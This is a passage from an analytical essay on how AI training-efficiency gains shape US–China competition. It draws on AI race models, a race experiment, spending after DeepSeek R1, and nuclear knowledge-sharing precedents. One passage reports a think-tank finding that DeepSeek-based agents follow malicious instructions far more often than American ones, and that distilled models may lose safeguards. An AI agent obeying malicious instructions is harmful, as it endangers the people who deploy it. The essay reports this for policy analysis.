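Some analysts expect the slow steps to matter much less once AI can do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of even months could then decide military superiority, and that American laboratories should guard their training methods far more closely. Dario Amodei argued more cautiously in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help to build better AI.

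Suppose, for example, that the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later, and that AI doubles the pace of research once models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and, in the six months before the follower does, makes as much progress as it used to make in 12. The follower is still six months behind, but those months now contain twice as much progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, they would contain five years' worth at the old pace. So the argument could still hold even though the lags measured in 2026 are short.

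The leader would still need enough compute for all the extra experiments and would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up. GenAI.mil took about nine months to reach 2 million weekly users, and some of them still couldn't build agents. At that speed, most of a six-month lead would be gone before the Pentagon had put the better model into use. A much stronger AI could also help with integration, but that hasn't been tested.

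A short lead is most plausibly valuable in hacking, because an attacker needs a model, some chips and a network connection, but no new ships or aircraft. The US government has also briefly treated models as strategic goods. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later.

Keeping training methods secret would protect only part of a lead. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers widely use distillation, often with outputs from American models. Secrecy about training methods doesn't prevent distillation, though it could preserve an advantage on the hardest tasks.

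### The argument that adoption matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends more on how widely a country uses a technology than on who invents it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States made larger economic gains because machine-based manufacturing spread more widely there, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

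In the simplest case, a country's gain is the average gain per user multiplied by the share of people who use the technology. If a better model saves its users 30% of their working time and a fifth of workers use it, the country saves 6% of its total working time. A weaker model that saves users 20% but reaches half the workforce saves the country 10%. So cheap, widely shared training methods favour the country with the most people who can put a model to work, even if another country developed them.

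China's official policy is close to this view. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Congress in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026). American officials also talk about adoption. Perry World House quotes a White House adviser who wants to maximise the use of American models on American hardware around the world. That would bring in revenue and influence, but Ding's argument is mainly about adoption at home.

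American companies' use of Chinese models supports Ding's argument. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and told the House committees that it had not paid a Chinese developer. In China itself, adoption of the country's open models is still shallow in some areas. Cheung and Lau found that most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots, and that officers used it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

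Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades and concern economic power, so they offer little evidence about a cyberattack in the first week of a war. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because many users need only a browser, and if it takes over engineering work, a large supply of engineers will matter less. Adoption can also be harmful. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports Georgetown researchers' warning that the PLA may use AI to make up for inexperienced officers, which could increase the risk of escalation.

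The evidence so far supports Ding's view for the economy and for most military office work. The case for a decisive lead is stronger in hacking, and it would become much stronger if AI clearly sped up AI research and the leader kept the results to itself. For now, keeping ordinary efficiency gains secret would probably harm a country more by slowing adoption at home than it would help the country abroad.

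### Other states and non-state groups

Efficiency gains that the United States and China share usually spread to others. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, training efficiency triples every year, and chip performance per dollar doubles every two years. The same result then costs about $24 million after one year, $5.6 million after two and $0.3 million after four. Pilz and colleagues expect this fall in cost (the "access effect") to put dangerous capabilities within reach of more actors, which makes coordination harder and raises the chance of accidents and misuse. They suggest that large developers use their head start to build defences, but this might fail in biotechnology, where attacks could be much easier than defence.

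Open-weight models reach other countries sooner because those countries don't have to repeat the training. Smaller states can adapt such a model to their own language and keep their data at home, but they may come to depend on the country that supplies the updates. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studied seven Chinese developers, argues that wide use of their systems gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the CNAS finding that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, which endangers whoever runs them.

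CNAS also wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do, as well as by how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for third parties, because a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's network only needs a model good enough for that network. The group still needs skill and some chips, but it can skip most of the integration that slows down an army. Anthropic has warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, which would make them easier for criminals to misuse.

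## Do efficiency gains make states race harder?

Efficiency gains have not slowed AI spending in the United States or China, but there is little direct evidence that they caused it to rise. In theory, they could either raise or lower spending. A developer has less reason to pay for research that a rival can copy, but it needs its own researchers to use what the rival publishes. In models where a race can end in a disaster for everyone, an efficiency gain can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on who gets it and how far apart the rivals are.

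### Research that a rival can use

A developer that publishes a training method gives away part of the method's value. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models how such spillovers affect research budgets in an industry with two firms. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost per product by 1 and its rival's by β, so β is the share of each result that the rival gets without paying.

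The research affects the rival's sales in two ways. The firm becomes a cheaper competitor, which takes sales from the rival, but the rival's own costs also fall, which lets it win sales back. In this model the rival's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1. The research harms the rival if less than half of it spills over and helps the rival if more than half does. Firms that plan their research jointly take this effect into account, while firms that decide separately ignore it. Separate firms therefore do less research than joint ones when

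β > 0.5.

The full solutions for each firm's research are

separate: (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint: (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²],

where a is the price at which nobody buys, A is the cost per product before any research, b is how fast the price falls as output grows, and γ is how fast research becomes more expensive. The table uses invented values, with a − A at 10 and bγ at 2.

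| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Fall in unit cost, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 |

Progress does not have to slow when each side does less research. When β rises from 0.2 to 0.8, separate firms do a third less, but their costs fall by as much as they did at 0.2 because each firm benefits more from the other's research.

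In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that general, early-stage research probably spills over more than developing a specific product does. By that standard, published training methods such as Muon and GRPO have a high β, and the methods that companies keep secret have a low one. Two governments funding open research separately would then spend less on it than under a joint plan.

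A shared efficiency gain also lowers the cost both firms start from. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formulas. If a new method lowers A for both firms, so that a − A rises from 10 to 12, each firm does 20% more research and produces 20% more. Further savings are worth more to a firm that sells more. Cheaper training could therefore raise spending on both sides for ordinary commercial reasons, even if neither side fears the other.

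### Research as the cost of learning

A firm that does no research may not be able to use what its rivals discover. Economists call the ability to use others' discoveries absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assume that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Under that assumption, spillovers can increase research, because each firm has to do its own research to benefit from the others' work.

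Anyone could read Keller Jordan's Muon method, for example, but Moonshot AI needed its own researchers to make it work in large models. If Moonshot had saved money by doing without them and waiting for American papers, it could not have used this one. A finished open-weight model is much easier to use, so it is more likely to replace a developer's own research. Publishing a method may therefore encourage a rival's research more than publishing a model does.

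The follower's position matters too. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe a country's productivity growth as the sum of its own innovation and an imitation term,

m(1/p − 1),

where p is the country's productivity as a share of the world's best and m is how intensively it imitates. If m is 0.2, imitation adds 20 percentage points a year for a country at half the leading level, but only five for one at 80%. A country near the frontier has to get most of its growth from its own research. One that is far behind has more to copy, but it may lack the skilled people to do so, in which case it can fall further behind even when everything is public.

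Chinese developers are only months behind and have many trained researchers, so American publications probably encourage Chinese research more than they replace it. This is a judgement, as neither pair of economists studied AI. Cohen and Levinthal show only that spillovers can raise research effort, so their theory doesn't rule out free-riding.

### Why a close race can be dangerous

In these economic models, more research is a benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e,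 where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which gives

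s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss training efficiency, but their formula suggests that the effect of a gain depends on which team gets it. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a method that saves both teams the same proportion of compute leaves the lead, and therefore the safety level, unchanged. The race becomes more dangerous if only the follower gains, and safer if only the leader does. Cheaper training could also bring in more teams through the access effect. The average risk rises from 83% with two teams to 92% with five when all teams know every team's capability, enmity is 1, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

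Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half and the loser values the donations as highly as its own success, the effective enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.1, safety would then double from 0.2 to 0.4. The proposal is for companies, and it is hard to see how a state could donate half of a military advantage.

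### When it is safer for the laggard to catch up

A follower that catches up can also become more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that want the same strategic technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up each period. Each period, it can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and more powerful versions are more likely to win. If a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, it runs a high risk of a disaster that harms both states. Deploying one level below its limit lowers that risk to δ₁. A state at level 3 can deploy without any risk.

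The result depends on two things: enmity, e, and the chance that the laggard's less advanced version would work, which can be written as w. When several technical conditions hold, there are three cases:

- If e × w is at most 2δ₁, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- If e × w is above 2δ₁ but below a higher threshold, the laggard waits while it is behind. The risk rises when it catches up, because both states then deploy.
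- If e × w is above the higher threshold, the laggard gambles while it is behind. The risk falls when it catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

If δ₁ is 1%, for example, an enmity of 0.2 and a 10% chance of success are just low enough for both states to wait. The model can have several equilibria, or sets of choices in which neither state gains by changing only its own choice. The three cases describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one.

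Armstrong and colleagues find that closer rivals are always more dangerous, while Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge makes a technology safer as well as more powerful. That assumption is doubtful for a training method such as Muon, which helps a developer get a better AI model from its chips but doesn't help it deploy the model safely. Their more reassuring result therefore applies less to efficiency gains than to research that also improves safety.

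Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can turn a laggard with no chance of winning into one capable enough to gamble, which could increase the risk dramatically. Efficiency gains could have this effect on countries that cannot afford large training runs today. China is well past that stage, so the effect of a gain on China depends on whether it closes the remaining gap.

They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their calculations, with fairly low enmity, states hold back when the most powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20%. Below 17%, states deploy that version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. If cheaper training also made safety tests cheaper, some of the safety benefit could disappear in the same way.

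### When both sides can slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American companies supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

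Each company in the model chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while neither company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Once either company's is, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means both companies eventually advance together at the speed of safety knowledge.

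In the simplest case, the hazard, or rate of disaster, is constant above the safety level. If both companies slow down from 1 to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps growing. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three ranges. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | Stable behaviour | Example |
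|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two amounts | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. Each will race if it expects the other to. Even in equilibria with pacing, a leader that is already far above the safety level may keep going, because during a long wait it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to danger.

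Fudenberg and Koh don't include compute or efficiency. One way to add an efficiency gain is to double the maximum speed to 2 while safety knowledge still advances at 0.5. The two limits in the example then rise to 1.5 and 3. At a hazard of 0.9, the companies could settle on either racing or pacing before the gain, but only racing is stable after it. Safety research would have to become three times as fast to restore the original limits.

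This calculation keeps the hazard constant. If danger grows as AI moves further ahead of safety, faster racing becomes more dangerous, which gives companies more reason to slow down. In the general model, faster progress in safety, more patience and higher risk each favour pacing. An efficiency gain is therefore most likely to encourage racing when it speeds up capabilities but not safety research, and when companies believe the danger is small.

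### What rivals know about each other

It isn't obvious whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
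|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The percentages are average risks of disaster. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows but unrealistic, since states have some idea of their own abilities. Public knowledge carries less risk than secrecy in the first row and more in the second.

Luck also matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a similar choice between safety and performance, but the better performer doesn't always win. If state i's performance is k_i, its chance of winning is

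exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)],

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With an m of 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. With an m of 20, it wins 88% of the time.

In this model, public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to win if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only when small leads are very decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 to illustrate the danger of discovering a close rival. The US government had given its satellite programme a low priority, but raised that priority after the launch and put its first satellite into orbit four months later.

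Efficiency gains make it harder to judge a rival by counting its chips, a problem Emery-Xu and colleagues don't consider. A government that doesn't know whether its rival gets three or ten times more out of the same compute each year can easily misjudge the gap between them. Published methods and open-weight models make capabilities easier to test. This openness would probably reduce the danger in most military office work, where a few months' lead seems to matter little. In hacking, where a small advantage may be worth more, openness could increase the pressure on two close rivals.

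Secret progress also makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company sees the other's new capabilities only after a fixed delay. At intermediate hazards, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. At very high hazards, pacing can survive any delay. A hidden training method could lengthen the delay, since a rival might see no unusual purchase of chips.

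Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. If both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and neither knows its own capability, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless they would have chosen maximum safety anyway. Cheaper training could make this more relevant, because a follower can afford to run more experiments that risk disaster.

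### An experiment with a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them a higher immediate payment. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

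Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Safe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Participants in every group often chose Unsafe.

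The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these results. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had just chosen Safe, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were, and more likely to the further behind they were. This effect just reached statistical significance in one version of the full statistical model (p = 0.048), but not in the other, which left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect reversed.

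The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This result was also exploratory, but it held in both versions.

The experiment is weak evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks, and somewhat better evidence that they copy a rival's risk-taking. It is little evidence of whether states would risk a catastrophe that would harm them all, because only the player who took the risk suffered from it. The participants were also individuals in short games, while governments have advisers, budgets and rules that could restrain them or make them slower to change course. If the result about falling behind applied to states, an efficiency gain that suddenly helped one of them would worry the other more than a gain that helped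 both.

### Do developers spend the savings on larger models?

Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that companies do not use efficiency gains to cut their training budgets. He thinks more intelligent models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on training better ones, and often increase their budgets. He runs a company that must persuade investors to pay for compute, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument can be made precise.

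Suppose that a developer buys E units of effective compute at a price P per unit, and that E is proportional to P^(−ε). The exponent ε measures how strongly demand responds to the price. Total spending is then proportional to P^(1−ε). A threefold efficiency gain cuts the price to a third and has these effects:

| ε | Change in effective compute | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Falls by 67% |
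| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | Falls by 42% |
| 1 | 3 times as much | None |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as much | Rises by 73% |

Amodei's claim means that ε is at least 1. Nobody can infer ε directly from the growth of AI budgets, because demand would have grown even without better methods. New products, cheaper capital and competition can all raise spending while efficiency improves.

The weeks around the release of DeepSeek's R1 are a useful test because many people noticed the efficiency of Chinese models at the same time. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, largely because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Developers did not act as if they needed fewer, and the table lists major investment plans that companies announced at the time.

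| Date in 2025 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current fiscal year |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners plan to invest $500 billion over four years in the Stargate project |
| 24 January | Meta plans capital spending of $60 to $65 billion for the year |
| 4 February | Alphabet plans about $75 billion |
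| 6 February | Amazon plans about $100 billion |
| 24 February | Alibaba plans at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years |

Microsoft's plan came before R1, and OpenAI and its partners must have begun negotiating Stargate before R1 too, since they announced it only a day after the release. Meta had probably settled most of its budget before DeepSeek became famous. Alphabet and Amazon had two weeks to reconsider and still announced large spending increases over 2024. Later revisions were also increases. In April Meta raised its range to $64 to $72 billion, citing more data centres and more expensive hardware, and in July Alphabet raised its plan to about $85 billion, citing demand for its cloud services.

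This is good evidence that a famous efficiency gain did not stop the growth in spending, but weak evidence that it caused the growth, because budgets were already rising and the companies gave other reasons. Those reasons may be incomplete, since a chief executive who feared DeepSeek might not tell investors. But there is no record of a company abandoning an earlier plan because of R1, which would be the best evidence of a response to a rival.

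The case for a causal effect is a little stronger in China. Alibaba announced its plan five weeks after R1 and said it would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than in the previous ten. DeepSeek had shown Chinese companies that a domestic model could compete, and many quickly started using it. That could have increased demand for Alibaba's data centres, giving Alibaba a reason to spend more even if it had no wish to beat an American company. Spending more for this reason would fit Amodei's argument, but it would not be racing.

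Rivalry shows most clearly in the speed of releases. On 27 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Its next model, o3-mini, appeared four days later, but Altman had said before DeepSeek released R1 that o3-mini was about two weeks away. His statement shows that OpenAI wanted to look faster, and perhaps that it became faster, but not whether it shortened any safety tests.

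### How the two governments reacted

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January and said the country had to focus on competing to win. In the same remarks, he called cheaper AI a good thing because companies could get the same result for less money. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced his bill to cut AI research ties with China.

Beijing treated DeepSeek as a national success. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on government policy on the day of R1's release, and Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February. Bank of China announced in January that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI industry, but the timing makes it unlikely that R1 was the reason. China's later travel restrictions for AI staff are better evidence of a competitive response,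 because officials wanted to keep valuable knowledge in the country.

Official reactions therefore changed the politics of AI more visibly than they changed public budgets. R1 was a concrete example of a capable Chinese rival, which American politicians could cite and Chinese officials had reason to protect. Part of the alarm came from misleading comparisons of DeepSeek's training cost with American companies' annual budgets.

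### Does China see AI as a race?

The language of a race may describe American policy better than Chinese policy. Perry World House distinguishes a race that a country can win from one in which it can only try to stay ahead. The Trump administration has adopted the first idea, while the Biden administration's view was closer to the second and resembled Beijing's. If the race can't be won, a country can seek advantages while also dealing with risks that affect both sides. China has also been quicker than the United States to pass laws on AI and set requirements for public chatbots.

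Perry World House adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, but this is at best partly true. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective. Chinese policy favours wide adoption of AI, but some of the companies that carry it out share their American competitors' ambition to build AGI.

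The difference matters for the choice of model. Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and their colleagues all assume a contest with one winner. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI in factories and offices, an American lead harms it less. In these models, that means lower enmity and therefore less risk-taking. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not require a winner, since both companies earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster. It better fits a long competition between two economies, but it still predicts racing when the danger seems small.

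A government can also race against a rival it has misunderstood. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production. The United States quickly built up its own force, and by the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An American government could make the same error today if it overestimates China's progress in AI, or mistakes a Chinese policy of wide AI adoption for a plan to win a decisive contest.

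## Can rival states share technical knowledge deliberately?

Rival states have deliberately shared technical knowledge before, mostly about how to keep dangerous technology safe. More efficient training methods are much harder to share, because they also strengthen the rival's best models. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and the American side expects to compare ways of testing models. Neither government has publicly offered the other its training methods.

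### A pact between a leader and a laggard

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

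In the model, two states add to their AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Research costs money, succeeds only some of the time, and can cause accidents that harm both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser bears a cost. The states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge only it has.

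Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. It never shares the breakthrough itself. No outside authority enforces the pact, but if the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to racing permanently.

In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period and research costs 1. Each state that does research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 to itself and 0.25 to its rival. If the leader has made seven discoveries and the laggard has five of them, the leader hands over the sixth when it makes an eighth. The two states then split the sixth discovery's benefit, so the leader loses 0.45 in every later period. If the leader refused to share, it would keep the 0.45, but the laggard would start researching, cause more accidents and perhaps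 reach the breakthrough first. By accepting the deal, the laggard saves the cost of research and still receives new knowledge, but it gives up its chance of winning.

The breakthrough is worth 1 per period to the winner and costs the loser 4. With these values, the pact holds at only one size of gap:

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would keep the pact | Would break it | Race |
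| 2 | Would keep it | Would keep it | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would break it | Would keep it | Race |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up racing. At 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it no longer needs to offer the laggard a deal for its restraint. Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it has less to fear from a race.

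The range also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a deal. At intermediate values, the gap may have to be neither too large nor too small, as in the table. If discoveries are worth too much compared with the damage from accidents, the states race whatever the size of the gap.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard can work better than paying it not to do research. If the leader only pays, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader then stops paying. Because the laggard can foresee this, it has reason to start racing earlier, so the two may never reach a deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise, though in some cases only payments work.

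The pact doesn't always require each side to observe the other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident happens or the laggard openly uses what it has learned. The laggard may still keep its promise if the breakthrough is far off or accidents do serious harm. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has run out of discoveries to share from one that is cheating.

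### The nuclear precedent for the pact

Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. The two superpowers then accepted further articles promising help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

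The treaty's effect is hard to isolate, because some of those countries also had a nuclear-armed ally protecting them. Some studies found that states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Shared civilian technology can therefore help a state move towards building a weapon it has promised not to build.

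A similar treaty would suit smaller countries better than China. The United States and the Soviet Union used the non-proliferation treaty to restrain other countries, and the Soviet Union did not give up its own weapons in exchange for reactors. China is only months behind in AI and has its own laboratories and chip industry. In the model's terms, it may well be too close to accept permanent second place. This can't be inferred directly from the lag in months, because the model measures the gap in discoveries.

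### Could training methods be what the leader shares?

Training methods seem at first to suit the pact. The model assumes that shared knowledge moves the laggard towards the breakthrough, and the leader protects itself by always holding back its latest discoveries. For example, an American developer could share the methods it used a year ago.

But offering most training methods gives the leader little bargaining power, because the laggard gets them anyway, as Moonshot AI got Muon. The leader would have to offer methods that would otherwise stay secret, and those belong to companies, which would want compensation or legal protection before giving them to a competitor. Withholding future methods would also do little to punish a laggard that can develop its own.

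Shared methods would also make the laggard's promise harder to check. Suppose the pact limits the laggard's training runs to 1e25 FLOP. If the leader then shares a method that makes training three times as compute-efficient, the laggard can stay within the limit and train a model that used to take 3e25 FLOP. The two sides would have to lower the limit to about 3.3e24 FLOP to keep the original restriction on performance. They would need to agree on the size of every gain, and researchers dispute those sizes even for published methods such as Muon.

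The leader could instead let the laggard use its models without explaining how it trained them, an option that Stafford and Trager mention in passing. This would protect the training methods but expose the models to distillation.

### When the United States helped to secure other countries' weapons

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who argues that adoption matters more than invention, has also studied when the United States shares nuclear safety and security technology. This technology makes an accidental or unauthorised explosion less likely. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he compares four cases:

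| Country | Period | Methods | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961 to 1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | After its 1998 nuclear tests | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | From the mid-1990s | Complex | Shared |

The United States shared basic methods for securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, including the idea behind permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The United States gained from sharing these methods because an accidental Soviet launch could have started a war.

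Ding's explanation is based on tacit knowledge. Engineers can share a simple lock by describing it in outline, but a complex safety system has to fit the particular weapon, and much of the necessary skill comes from practice. Engineers from both countries would have to work together for a long time, and each side might learn secrets about the other's weapons. Governments therefore need to trust the scientists involved, and the scientists need to trust each other. American and Soviet scientists had worked together on ways to verify arms agreements before the Soviet Union collapsed, so Russian laboratories already had trusting relationships with American scientists when the United States offered more advanced help.

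Four cases can't show that trust between scientists was decisive. Russia in the 1990s was also weaker and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and Washington feared that someone might steal Russian warheads. Either fact could explain both the closer contact between scientists and the decision to share. Ding's account still explains why a government might want to help a rival but be unable to.

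American and Chinese nuclear work shows how fragile such relationships are. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that scientific contacts began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, power and safety. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1994, but these ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. Some expert contact later resumed, and from 2014 to 2020 Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that this work built on long relationships between scientists.

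In 2016, the two governments jointly opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive, but a better optimiser makes an AI model more capable per unit of compute, whether the developer is building a translation service or a hacking tool. A government that shares the optimiser can't limit it to safe uses.

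The simplest nuclear methods were the easiest to share deliberately, because a short explanation revealed little else. In AI, however, a short formula such as GRPO's can contain the whole advance. Simple training methods spread so easily that governments have little left to decide about sharing them, unless they stop researchers from publishing.

Complex training methods are closer to Ding's hard cases. Engineers would probably have to work together inside each other's companies to pass on the skill of keeping a large training run stable. Such an exchange is unlikely because Beijing now controls the foreign travel of leading AI staff and American companies guard their training methods. It would also strengthen a competitor, whereas the engineers who worked on Russian warheads were reducing a danger to both countries.

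### Which AI research could rivals share?
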